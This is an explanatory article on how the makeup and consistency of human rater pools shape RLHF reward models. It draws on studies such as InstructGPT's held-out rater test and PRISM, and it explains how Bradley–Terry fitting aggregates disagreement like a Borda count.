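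Geva and colleagues then trained a model on questions from most of OpenBookQA's contributors and tested it on questions from five others. They did this with five different groups of five, and accuracy was between 12 and 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and the worst drop on the largest, which has about 400,000 examples, was about 5 points. The contributors wrote whole questions, which reflect a person's habits far more than a click on the better of two outputs does, so the drops for a reward model are likely to be smaller. The paper's recommendation that test data come from different people than the training data still applies.

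Comparisons are also linked when they come from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine outputs, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled InstructGPT's comparisons into one dataset and treated each as separate, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons from a ranking together fixed the overfitting, but the data still contained only the opinions of people who had seen the prompt.

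Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring such links affects model testing. They simulated two models from real ratings, one matching the raters and the other with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and asked how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored who had rated what, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but they needed 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. This work concerns evaluation, but reward-model training data have the same structure.

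### InstructGPT's test on held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their reward model depended on particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and tested it on the fifth, holding out each group in turn and using three random starting points. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out raters with 69.6%.

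The gap of only 2.8 percentage points is good evidence that the reward model had not mainly memorised individual raters' quirks, and that a different few dozen people from the same source would have produced a broadly similar model. This counts against the criticism that InstructGPT simply reflects the personal taste of 40 freelancers.

But the raters in all five groups came through the same vendors, passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. If all of them liked bulleted lists more than the public does, a reward model trained on four groups would still predict the fifth group's preferences well. This kind of cross-validation only detects differences within the pool, so it would miss any bias that all the raters share.

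The averages can also hide larger gaps. An overall drop of 2.8 points could be a drop of 28 points on a tenth of the comparisons and none on the rest. If that tenth contained the political and religious prompts, the reward model would poorly predict new raters' preferences on the subjects where the choice of raters matters most. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by subject.

The reward model was also too inaccurate to make the comparison very sensitive. The raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84% of them would choose the more popular output, so a perfect predictor of the pool's majority would score about 84%. A reward model that scores 72% makes many errors unrelated to whose ratings it was trained on, and these errors can obscure differences between groups.

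In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues used held-out raters who had not been screened. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. Because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, almost anyone might have made that choice. The result is weak evidence about whether people outside the pool would have wanted a more cautious or more informal InstructGPT. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and said they still needed to study broader groups of users and prompts on which people disagree.

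### How much individuals differ

PRISM, with its much larger and more varied pool, allows a closer look at individual raters. The 8.6% cut in prediction error that Raj achieved with *PEBS* came from converting a shared reward model's output $r$ into a separate predicted score for each rater:

$$\text{score}_j = \alpha_j r + \beta_j.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is how generously rater $j$ scores in general, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is how much the rater's scores change when the reward changes by one point. Fitting both numbers separately for each rater is risky when the rater has given few ratings. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the average of all raters, more strongly when the estimate is less certain.

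The typical error fell from 25.5 points out of 100 to 23.3. The offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%, which was most of the gain. By a rough calculation, that 7.5% reduction implies a correlation of about 0.14 between scores from the same rater, after accounting for the reward model's predictions. This is nearly three times the 0.05 in the earlier example.

However, this correlation doesn't carry over to comparisons. When one person compares two outputs, the offset applies to both and cancels out, so a generous rater and a harsh one can make identical choices. This is an advantage of asking for comparisons instead of scores. The slope doesn't cancel, so if one rater turns a given difference in quality into 5 points and another turns it into 40, the Bradley–Terry model would treat the second rater as much more decisive, and a pooled fit would be wrong for both.

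The evidence that these differences matter for comparisons is modest. Raj found that the correction improved the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, but a minority of raters accounted for the gain, and the median pair barely changed. Because PEBS keeps the shared ordering, it can show that the pooled model is too confident or not confident enough for a given person, but it can't identify people who would order the outputs differently.

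Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English each explained less than 2% of the variation between raters in the fitted offsets and slopes. A few people from each demographic group would therefore be a poor substitute for a large number of raters.

For a fixed number of labels, the average is most precise when each label comes from a different person. But PEBS needs about five ratings per person before it beats the pooled fit, and with about three it does worse. A developer who wants to study individuals therefore has to collect several ratings from each person, which makes the average less precise.

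### Why a small pool can look better than it is

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a case where a reward model got worse as the pool of raters grew, although one might expect it to improve if more raters give a better estimate of the average preference. The experiments used simulated robots, not language models. Raters watched pairs of short clips of robots moving and chose the better one, a reward model learned from those choices, and a policy trained on the reward model's scores. The simulator then graded the policy on the actual task.

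The researchers drew pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 raters while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. They compared an ordinary reward model with a mixture of four reward models, weighted for each clip by a small network. The two did about equally well with 10 raters, but with 100 the mixture averaged 84.3 on the benchmark's standard score for walking and running tasks, and the ordinary model 77.4. Most of that gap came from a drop in the ordinary model's score as the pool grew, since the mixture's score hardly changed.

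Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting standards. One person may prefer a steady gait and another speed, and a single model can't fully match both. Ten people have fewer conflicting standards, so their choices are easier to fit.

Another possible explanation is that a larger pool contains more careless people. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the ordinary model lost about 6.8 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped, and the mixture lost about 3.4. Because the mixture also handles random noise better, we can't tell from its advantage at 100 raters how much of the problem came from real differences of opinion. The mixture also assigns weights by clip, without using the rater's identity.

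No simulator can provide a final grade for a language model, so developers often have to judge their data by how well raters agree and how accurately the reward model predicts them. A small pool of raters tends to do well on both measures. Its labels are easy to fit partly because the pool leaves out people who would have disagreed. A developer who moved from 10 raters to 100 and saw accuracy fall might conclude that the new raters were worse, even though the earlier figure had measured agreement among only ten people.

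### How stable one person's answers are

The derivation assumes each rater has a settled average view with random variation around it. To test how settled those views are, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, with both exchanges in each pair scored by the same person. In 136 pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the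 second. The researchers picked the 44 cases for their large differences, so these shares describe only inconsistent ratings and don't indicate how common such ratings are.

If such changes are random, they are part of the within-rater variance, and more labels will average them out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the changes also tend to go in one direction, which more labels would not correct. Their evidence comes from a dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

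The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They then split the raters at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. The consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting any rating above 50 as a vote that it was.

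Drawing raters only from the consistent half reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11%, while drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The published figure of 18.6% appears to add the two tests together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it compares a rater's scores on different prompts within a theme, not repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt asks how to spot signs of self-harm in a friend and another asks for methods of self-harm. A rater who gives both 90 counts as consistent, while one who gives them 10 and 95 counts as inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at graded levels of harm, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been reading more carefully. People who rate almost everything as harmful also give scores near the top of the scale, which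 leaves their ratings less room to vary within the more alarming themes. That could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness even if everyone's answers were reliable.

Filtering by this measure may therefore remove dissent as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention wasn't the only cause. They also found that demographics, politics and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably doesn't remove one easily identified group. It could still remove people who have little in common except a more permissive view of harm. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits and combinations of traits explained about 7% of the variation in ratings, which is modest but more than pure noise would produce.

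Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help show whether the filter removes a point of view, which would produce the same permissive ratings again, or noise, which would not. But PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

In either case, the flips are evidence that small panels can be unstable. PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, where majorities are thin. If 55% of a pool considers a prompt harmful, most of a random panel of five will judge it harmless about 41% of the time. Reversals are probably rarer on ordinary prompts, but many developers collect only one judgement per comparison, which is even less stable.

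A rater's judgement may also change with fatigue or distress. If these states vary independently between raters and favour no particular answer, their effects average out like other noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on shifts that many raters share, for example after weeks of reading disturbing material for the same vendor. If 20% of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the pool as a whole becomes 3 points more likely to choose one. A larger pool working under the same conditions would shift by the same amount. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and checking whether strain affects preference ratings would require records of when each person worked and what they had just read.

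## What a homogeneous group of raters does to the reward model

Recruiting more raters from a biased source reduces random error but not bias, so the reward model converges on the wrong answer. The size of that bias depends on how skewed the pool is and how differently the missing people would have chosen.

### How a skewed pool reverses a preference

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two outputs better serves a population made up of two groups. Members of group A prefer output 1 by 1 point, and members of group B prefer output 2 by 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a member of A chooses output 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and a member of B chooses it with probability $\sigma(-3)$, about 5%.

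If A is 60% of the population, output 2 has the higher average utility, because the 40% who want it care three times as much. It also wins 54% of comparisons in a representative pool. But if A makes up 90% of the developer's pool, output 1 wins $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.047$, or 66% of comparisons, and gets the higher learned reward.

| | Representative pool | Skewed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 60% | 90% |
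| Output 1's average utility minus output 2's, within the pool | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Comparisons that output 1 wins | 46% | 66% |
| Output 1's learned reward minus output 2's | −0.17 | +0.68 |

The reward model fits the skewed pool's choices perfectly, and no rater made a mistake. Optimisation then magnifies the error that comes from using a skewed pool. Suppose the starting model produces the two outputs equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. Training on the representative pool's reward gives a policy that produces output 2 about five times as often as output 1, whereas training on the skewed pool's reward gives one that produces output 1 about 860 times as often as output 2.

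More ratings from the skewed pool make the problem slightly worse, because they reduce the chance that output 2 wins a majority by luck. That chance is about 5% with 25 comparisons, each from a different rater, and below 0.1% with 100.

For any two groups, the error in output 1's share of wins is

$$(q - p)(s_A - s_B),$$

where $p$ is A's share of the population, $q$ is its share of the pool, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates at which the two groups choose output 1. In the example, that is $0.3 \times 0.684$, or about 20 percentage points. The formula has no term for the number of ratings. It also shows that a skew does damage only in proportion to how differently the groups choose. If their rates differed by 5 points instead of 68, the same pool would be off by 1.5 points, and it would reverse only those comparisons on which the population was almost evenly split.

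### How far groups differ

Developers can often estimate, at least roughly, how skewed their group of raters is. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, for example, and none was 65 or older. It is harder to find out how people from the missing groups would have chosen, which is one reason researchers created the PRISM dataset.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the UK and US censuses. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".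 The dataset links 68,371 scored answers to their raters' profiles. All the raters spoke English, and the pool still leaned white, Western and educated.

The models' ranking depended on who did the scoring. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. The top ten also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 raters, so some of these differences may be noise. Raters chose their own topics, which makes groups harder to compare. But when Kirk and colleagues looked at near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", people still scored the answers differently.

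The same researchers tested what happens when an unrepresentative group decides for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group of raters, selected the model that group scored highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Representative groups of 100 tended to choose better models for the US public than smaller representative groups or groups of 100 men.

Groups of 100 white raters appeared to choose better models for the public as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse models for people who were not white. Perhaps a group with fewer conflicting tastes settles more reliably on the majority's favourite. A developer who checked only the population average would have missed the harm to the minority. These groups were choosing among finished models, which is a much coarser decision than training a reward model.

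Age may matter more than other traits, which is worrying for a rater pool as young as InstructGPT's. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

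The three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference can move one several places.

Judgements of individual outputs avoid that problem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, in which case the differences in scale points are smaller than the percentages suggest.

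People in the same group also disagreed. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. An alpha of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

In a narrower study, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one. They chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for graduates. If 40% of graduates accepted it, about 35% of the high-school group would. A pool with 30 percentage points too many graduates would then overstate acceptance by less than 2 points. Age and politics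 had effects of similar size, and gender had none.

Demographic traits therefore predict one person's choices poorly. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, each trait explained under 2% of the variation in how raters used the scale. In general opinion surveys, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles and only 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks.

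A skewed pool can still give the wrong result when the figures are this low. Suppose one half of a population chooses output 1 60% of the time and the other half chooses it 40% of the time. Knowing which half someone belongs to explains only 4% of the variation in individual choices. But a pool drawn entirely from the first half would overstate the population's preference for output 1 by 10 percentage points. On any comparison with the same gap where the population chose output 1 between 40% and 50% of the time, most of the pool's choices would favour the output that the population liked less. Adding raters from the same half would average out individual differences but would not remove the error caused by the gap between the halves.

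### Training on one group's ratings

A more direct test is to train separate models on different groups' ratings and compare them. Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers to predict fairness judgements, using labels from one group at a time, and tested each classifier on every group. The classifiers mostly did not do best on the group that trained them. Those trained on Republicans' labels predicted Republicans' judgements with 58.9% accuracy, and those trained on Democrats' labels predicted the same judgements with 58.8% accuracy. For people aged 38 and over, classifiers trained on younger people's labels did better (62.9%) than those trained on the older group's own (59.1%).

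This is only weak evidence that the pool doesn't matter. Guessing scores 50% on the accuracy measure, so the classifiers had learned little from any of the raters. The labels in this experiment also recorded what raters thought the average American would say, not what they thought themselves.

Those guesses matter because, under Coyne's evidence model, raters would answer this sort of question about their community. Lerner and colleagues found that the guesses still depended on who was guessing, so asking a narrow pool of raters to speak for the public does not make the pool representative. Race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity all clearly affected the guesses, whereas only age, politics and education clearly affected raters' own opinions.

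Ali and colleagues found a more consistent effect. They used DPO to fine-tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then had GPT-4o mini score their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

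Only the raters changed between these runs, so this is good evidence that a group's views affect the model's behaviour. The effect is modest, though. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by about 24 points compared with no fine-tuning, which is about seven times the effect of the raters' gender.

GPT-4o mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard. Black raters had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so their ratings provided a weaker training signal for change. The scores therefore show that the models diverged, but not which group's idea of emotional awareness was better.

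### Audits of finished reward models

Other researchers have tested whose views existing reward models match. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used 493 questions from US opinion surveys, along with conversations from PRISM. For each question, a reward model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages, treated them as the shares of a population giving each answer, and compared them with the real shares in 60 demographic groups. Fit ranges from 0, when the two sets of shares are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

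The choice of reward model affected the fit more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, the fit with all raters together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven reward models. But the rankings of the survey groups tended to be similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings were much more similar for income groups (0.91) than for ethnic groups (0.3).

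The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models copy their raters, since the commercial pools we know about included many graduates. Elle's method may partly explain the result. When a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the conversion produces nearly equal shares, which will resemble the opinions of any group whose members are evenly split. Groups with more uniform opinions, such as people at the political extremes, will then appear poorly matched by every reward model. This would also help explain why the order of the groups was so stable.

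In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used real choices instead. They took pairs of answers that PRISM raters had scored and checked how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the same answer as the rater. For each demographic attribute, they then calculated the gap in agreement rate between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

| Attribute | Smallest gap among nine reward models (points) | Median gap | Largest gap |
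|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |

Religion appears to matter most, but chance widens the gap between the best and worst groups when an attribute has many small groups. If a reward model agreed with everyone exactly 65% of the time, and a researcher divided raters into ten groups with 200 comparisons each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points. With two groups of that size, the gap would be about 4 points. Li and colleagues divided religion into ten groups, some probably tiny, and gender into three.

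The significance tests take group size into account, and the religion gap was statistically significant in eight of the nine reward models. But the tests treat each comparison as independent, and PRISM raters each made many comparisons. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as also happens with labels from a small pool of raters.

Even a real gap may not come from the rater pool. People who score inconsistently will agree less with any reward model, and people who struggle with English may score less consistently. The groups also wrote different prompts, some of them harder to judge. As Li and colleagues point out, developers often leave no record of who supplied the ratings, so nobody can check whether the groups the reward model matches poorly were missing from the pool.

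In a second test in the same paper, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions from the point of view of various groups. Reward models gave higher scores to answers written from a non-religious point of view than to those written from the point of view of any religion. But language models tend to caricature the groups they imitate. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10% among real people. A low score for an answer GPT-4o wrote from a Muslim point of view is therefore poor evidence about how a reward model scores answers that actual Muslims prefer.

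### Where nearly everyone agrees

If groups choose alike, $s_A - s_B$ is close to zero and even a badly skewed pool does little harm. For example, a reward model can learn from a narrow pool that an answer should name the right president. A defender of narrow pools can argue that much of what RLHF teaches is like this, including the most important part, safety.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, give this argument a mathematical form. They consider an agent that takes a series of actions, and they split each rater's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

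$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $z$ is the kind of rater. The shared part of the reward is zero for safe actions and $-K$ for unsafe ones. If the personal part always lies between $-R$ and $R$ for each action, its totals for two courses of $L$ actions can differ by at most $2LR$. If $K > 2LR$, a single unsafe action outweighs any difference in taste, so every rater prefers every safe course to every unsafe one. A reward model with unlimited data learns to rank them the same way, whatever the mix of raters.

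Lin and Brown also prove that once one kind of rater supplies a large enough share of the data, the reward model ranks all behaviour exactly as that kind of rater does, even where other raters disagree. The required share is never below half, and it depends on how far apart the disputed options are in the dominant group's ranking. If there are 100 possible behaviours, and the dominant group ranks at least 50 others between any two that raters dispute, a share above 66% is enough.

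In experiments with simulated agents, all users wanted the agent to avoid forbidden areas, but some wanted a low speed and others a high one. Those who wanted a low speed supplied ten times as much data. The reward model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also overvalued the low speed the majority preferred.

The safety result depends on the size of $K$. It requires every rater to rank any unsafe output below any safe one, however useless. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to do nearly the opposite during training, putting helpfulness above harmlessness. People also disagree about what is unsafe. Ali and colleagues found differing ratings for about 85% of the answers they studied, although those answers came from an unfiltered model and concerned a contentious subject. The argument probably holds for instructions for making a bomb, but it is much weaker for a crude joke or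 blunt medical advice.

Raters in PRISM's survey also seemed to agree on the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers, giving each an average score of 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether a model should reflect their values, they gave an average score of 54, with answers spread widely across the scale.

A developer also can't use agreement within the pool to decide which questions the pool can safely settle, because a homogeneous pool will agree about many things that divide the public. Ties can mislead in a similar way. Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but this may only mean that ordinary conversations seldom test a model's safety.

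### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it already has biases before it is trained on ratings. Some of the bias that critics blame on raters may come from that language model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. When one developer trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same ratings, the highest-scoring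 answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The language models showed the same leanings in their word probabilities even before any fine-tuning.

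This is strong evidence that identical raters can produce different reward models, but how much this matters in practice is less clear. Few raters ever compare one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so the test covers a case where the ratings give little guidance and leanings inherited from the base model have the most influence. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the base model than full training would.

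The about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022 would have been enough to close the Llama–Gemma gap in these small models. But the gap between the base models generally grew with size, so larger reward models might need more comparisons.

Inherited preferences also affect how reward models score full answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when grouped by the ratings used to train them. The ratings also had an effect, as reward models trained on comparisons collected for a model called Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

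Pretraining therefore can't replace the rater pool as an explanation. Li and colleagues tested two reward models that share a Mistral base but were trained on different comparisons, and their gaps between religious groups were 14.9 and 9.9 points. That difference could have come from many features of the data, or from noise. Ali and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence because it changed only the group of raters and found consistent effects across seven base models.

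The exact solution to the RLHF objective depends on both the starting model and the reward. The starting model has leanings from pretraining, and so does the reward if the developer built the reward model on the same base. Replacing a narrow pool of raters with a broad one changes only the reward, and only where the new raters' choices conflict with what the base model already favoured. A narrow pool provides less of that conflict, and if its raters happen to share the base model's preferences, their choices will not correct those preferences.

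## How one score hides disagreement among raters

Even a rater pool that matches the target population exactly can lead the reward model to rank outputs wrongly. In the earlier example, members of group A prefer output 1 by one point and members of group B prefer output 2 by three. Output 1 therefore has the higher average utility only if A makes up more than 75% of the population. But output 1 wins most comparisons once A's share passes 66.2%, so when the share is between 66.2% and 75%, the reward model favors output 1 even though output 2 has the higher average utility.

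When A's share is between those two values, representative data produce the wrong ranking. If A is 70% of both the population and the pool, output 1 wins 52.6% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although output 2 is worth 0.2 points more per person on average. Recruiting more raters or different ones would not help, because the pool already has the same mix of groups as the population.

### What a comparison leaves out

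Comparisons do not record how strongly a rater prefers an output, but under the Bradley–Terry model they still reflect some of that strength, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Members of B pick their favourite 95% of the time and members of A 73% of the time. These rates are 45 and 23 points above an even split, so a member of B counts for about twice as much as a member of A, but should count for three times as much.

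How well the comparisons reflect the strength of preferences depends on how closely raters' choices follow utility. If everyone were half as sensitive to a given difference in utility, output 1 would win once A's share passed 72.2%, close to the correct 75%. If everyone were twice as sensitive, the threshold would be 56.6%. If nobody ever chose against their own preference, a bare majority would be enough, and the comparisons would contain no information about B's stronger feelings. Consistent raters therefore reveal less about how much they care. Carelessness doesn't fix this, because mistakes made out of boredom are unrelated to how much is at stake.

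A better algorithm can't recover the missing information from the same data. When A's share is exactly 66.2%, raters split evenly between the two outputs, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Output 2 is worth 0.35 points more on average in the divided population, while the two outputs are worth the same in the indifferent one, but the comparisons look identical. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

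The same loss affects trade-offs within one person's ratings. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two versions of a model. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other improves the style of its answers to two prompts. The stylish version wins two comparisons to one, although almost anyone would rather have the correction. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of each improvement from how consistently raters prefer it. Raters nearly always prefer text without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so both improvements get a similar lead.

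Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one output with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of outputs. The raters reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better output. In one test, raters also said which of two model versions they preferred overall, where the versions differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the version they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on payments matched the raters' overall preference 92% of the time and training on choices matched it 33% of the time.

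The direction of a preference was usually enough on its own, but it did badly when the strength of the preference mattered. The payments were hypothetical, and there were only five raters. The method also rescales each rater's payments to have the same spread. That suits the paper's aim of capturing a single developer's priorities, but it removes differences in how strongly people care overall. If members of B cared three times as much as members of A about everything, rescaling would make the two groups count equally.

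### Why the scores follow a voting rule

When there are more than two outputs, the ranking of any two also depends on what else the raters compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They proved the result mentioned earlier, that when there is hidden context the scores rank outputs by their Borda count, or average chance of winning a comparison:

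$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The average runs over the other outputs $y'$ for the same prompt, weighted by how often they appear in the comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments and give a short proof. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score would increase the loss. That is true only when each output's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the outputs in the same order as their actual shares of wins.

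Suppose people ask a model about a worrying symptom, and it can give a blunt answer, a hedged answer or a refusal. Sixty percent of people like the blunt answer best and the refusal least. The other 40% like the hedged answer best and the blunt answer least. Everyone always chooses the response they prefer.

| Output | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
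|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Hedged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 70% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 20% |

The blunt answer has the highest average utility, and a majority of raters prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model scores the hedged answer highest because it beats the refusal every time. If the developer had not included a refusal, the blunt answer would have scored highest. If the developer had added a second refusal with slightly different wording, the hedged answer would have won 80% of its comparisons. Adding or removing an output that nobody likes best can therefore change which output the reward model scores highest.

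Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain that, under the rule, each rater in effect contributes an output's rank among the available outputs, not its utility. In the example, the blunt answer would still win only 60% of its comparisons if it were worth 100 to its supporters instead of 1.

This can be an advantage. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours compromises that most people accept over outputs that divide them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to stronger feelings could be dangerous, because the system might serve the people with the most extreme preferences.

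In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time and leaves poorer students without information they need to pay for college. Part of the problem is that the company's customers are richer than students in general. But a perfectly representative pool of raters could produce the same result if students who need the grant were a minority.

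Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when raters disagree, the scores rank outputs by average utility if the differences between raters act like random noise that is equally large for every output. This assumption may fit small differences in taste, but it does not fit raters who fall into camps, because a rater's camp affects their opinion of some outputs much more than others.

The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. Real reward models have to score outputs that nobody rated, so they use the same parameters for all outputs, which can introduce further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when such a model scores each output as a weighted sum of its features, it can rank two outputs in the opposite order from every rater.

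Borda also rewards strategic voting. If supporters of the blunt answer falsely claimed to prefer refusals to hedged answers, the hedged answer's share of wins would fall to 40% and the blunt answer would come first. Hired raters rarely have a reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Learning a range of scores

Disagreement can show up in the data even when nobody recorded which rater made each choice. In the example, the blunt answer wins 60% of comparisons against both hedged answers and refusals, although hedged answers always beat refusals. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce this pattern, because an answer that narrowly beats the hedged one should beat the refusal almost every time. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved that when raters belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model will have some prediction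 error no matter how large the network is.

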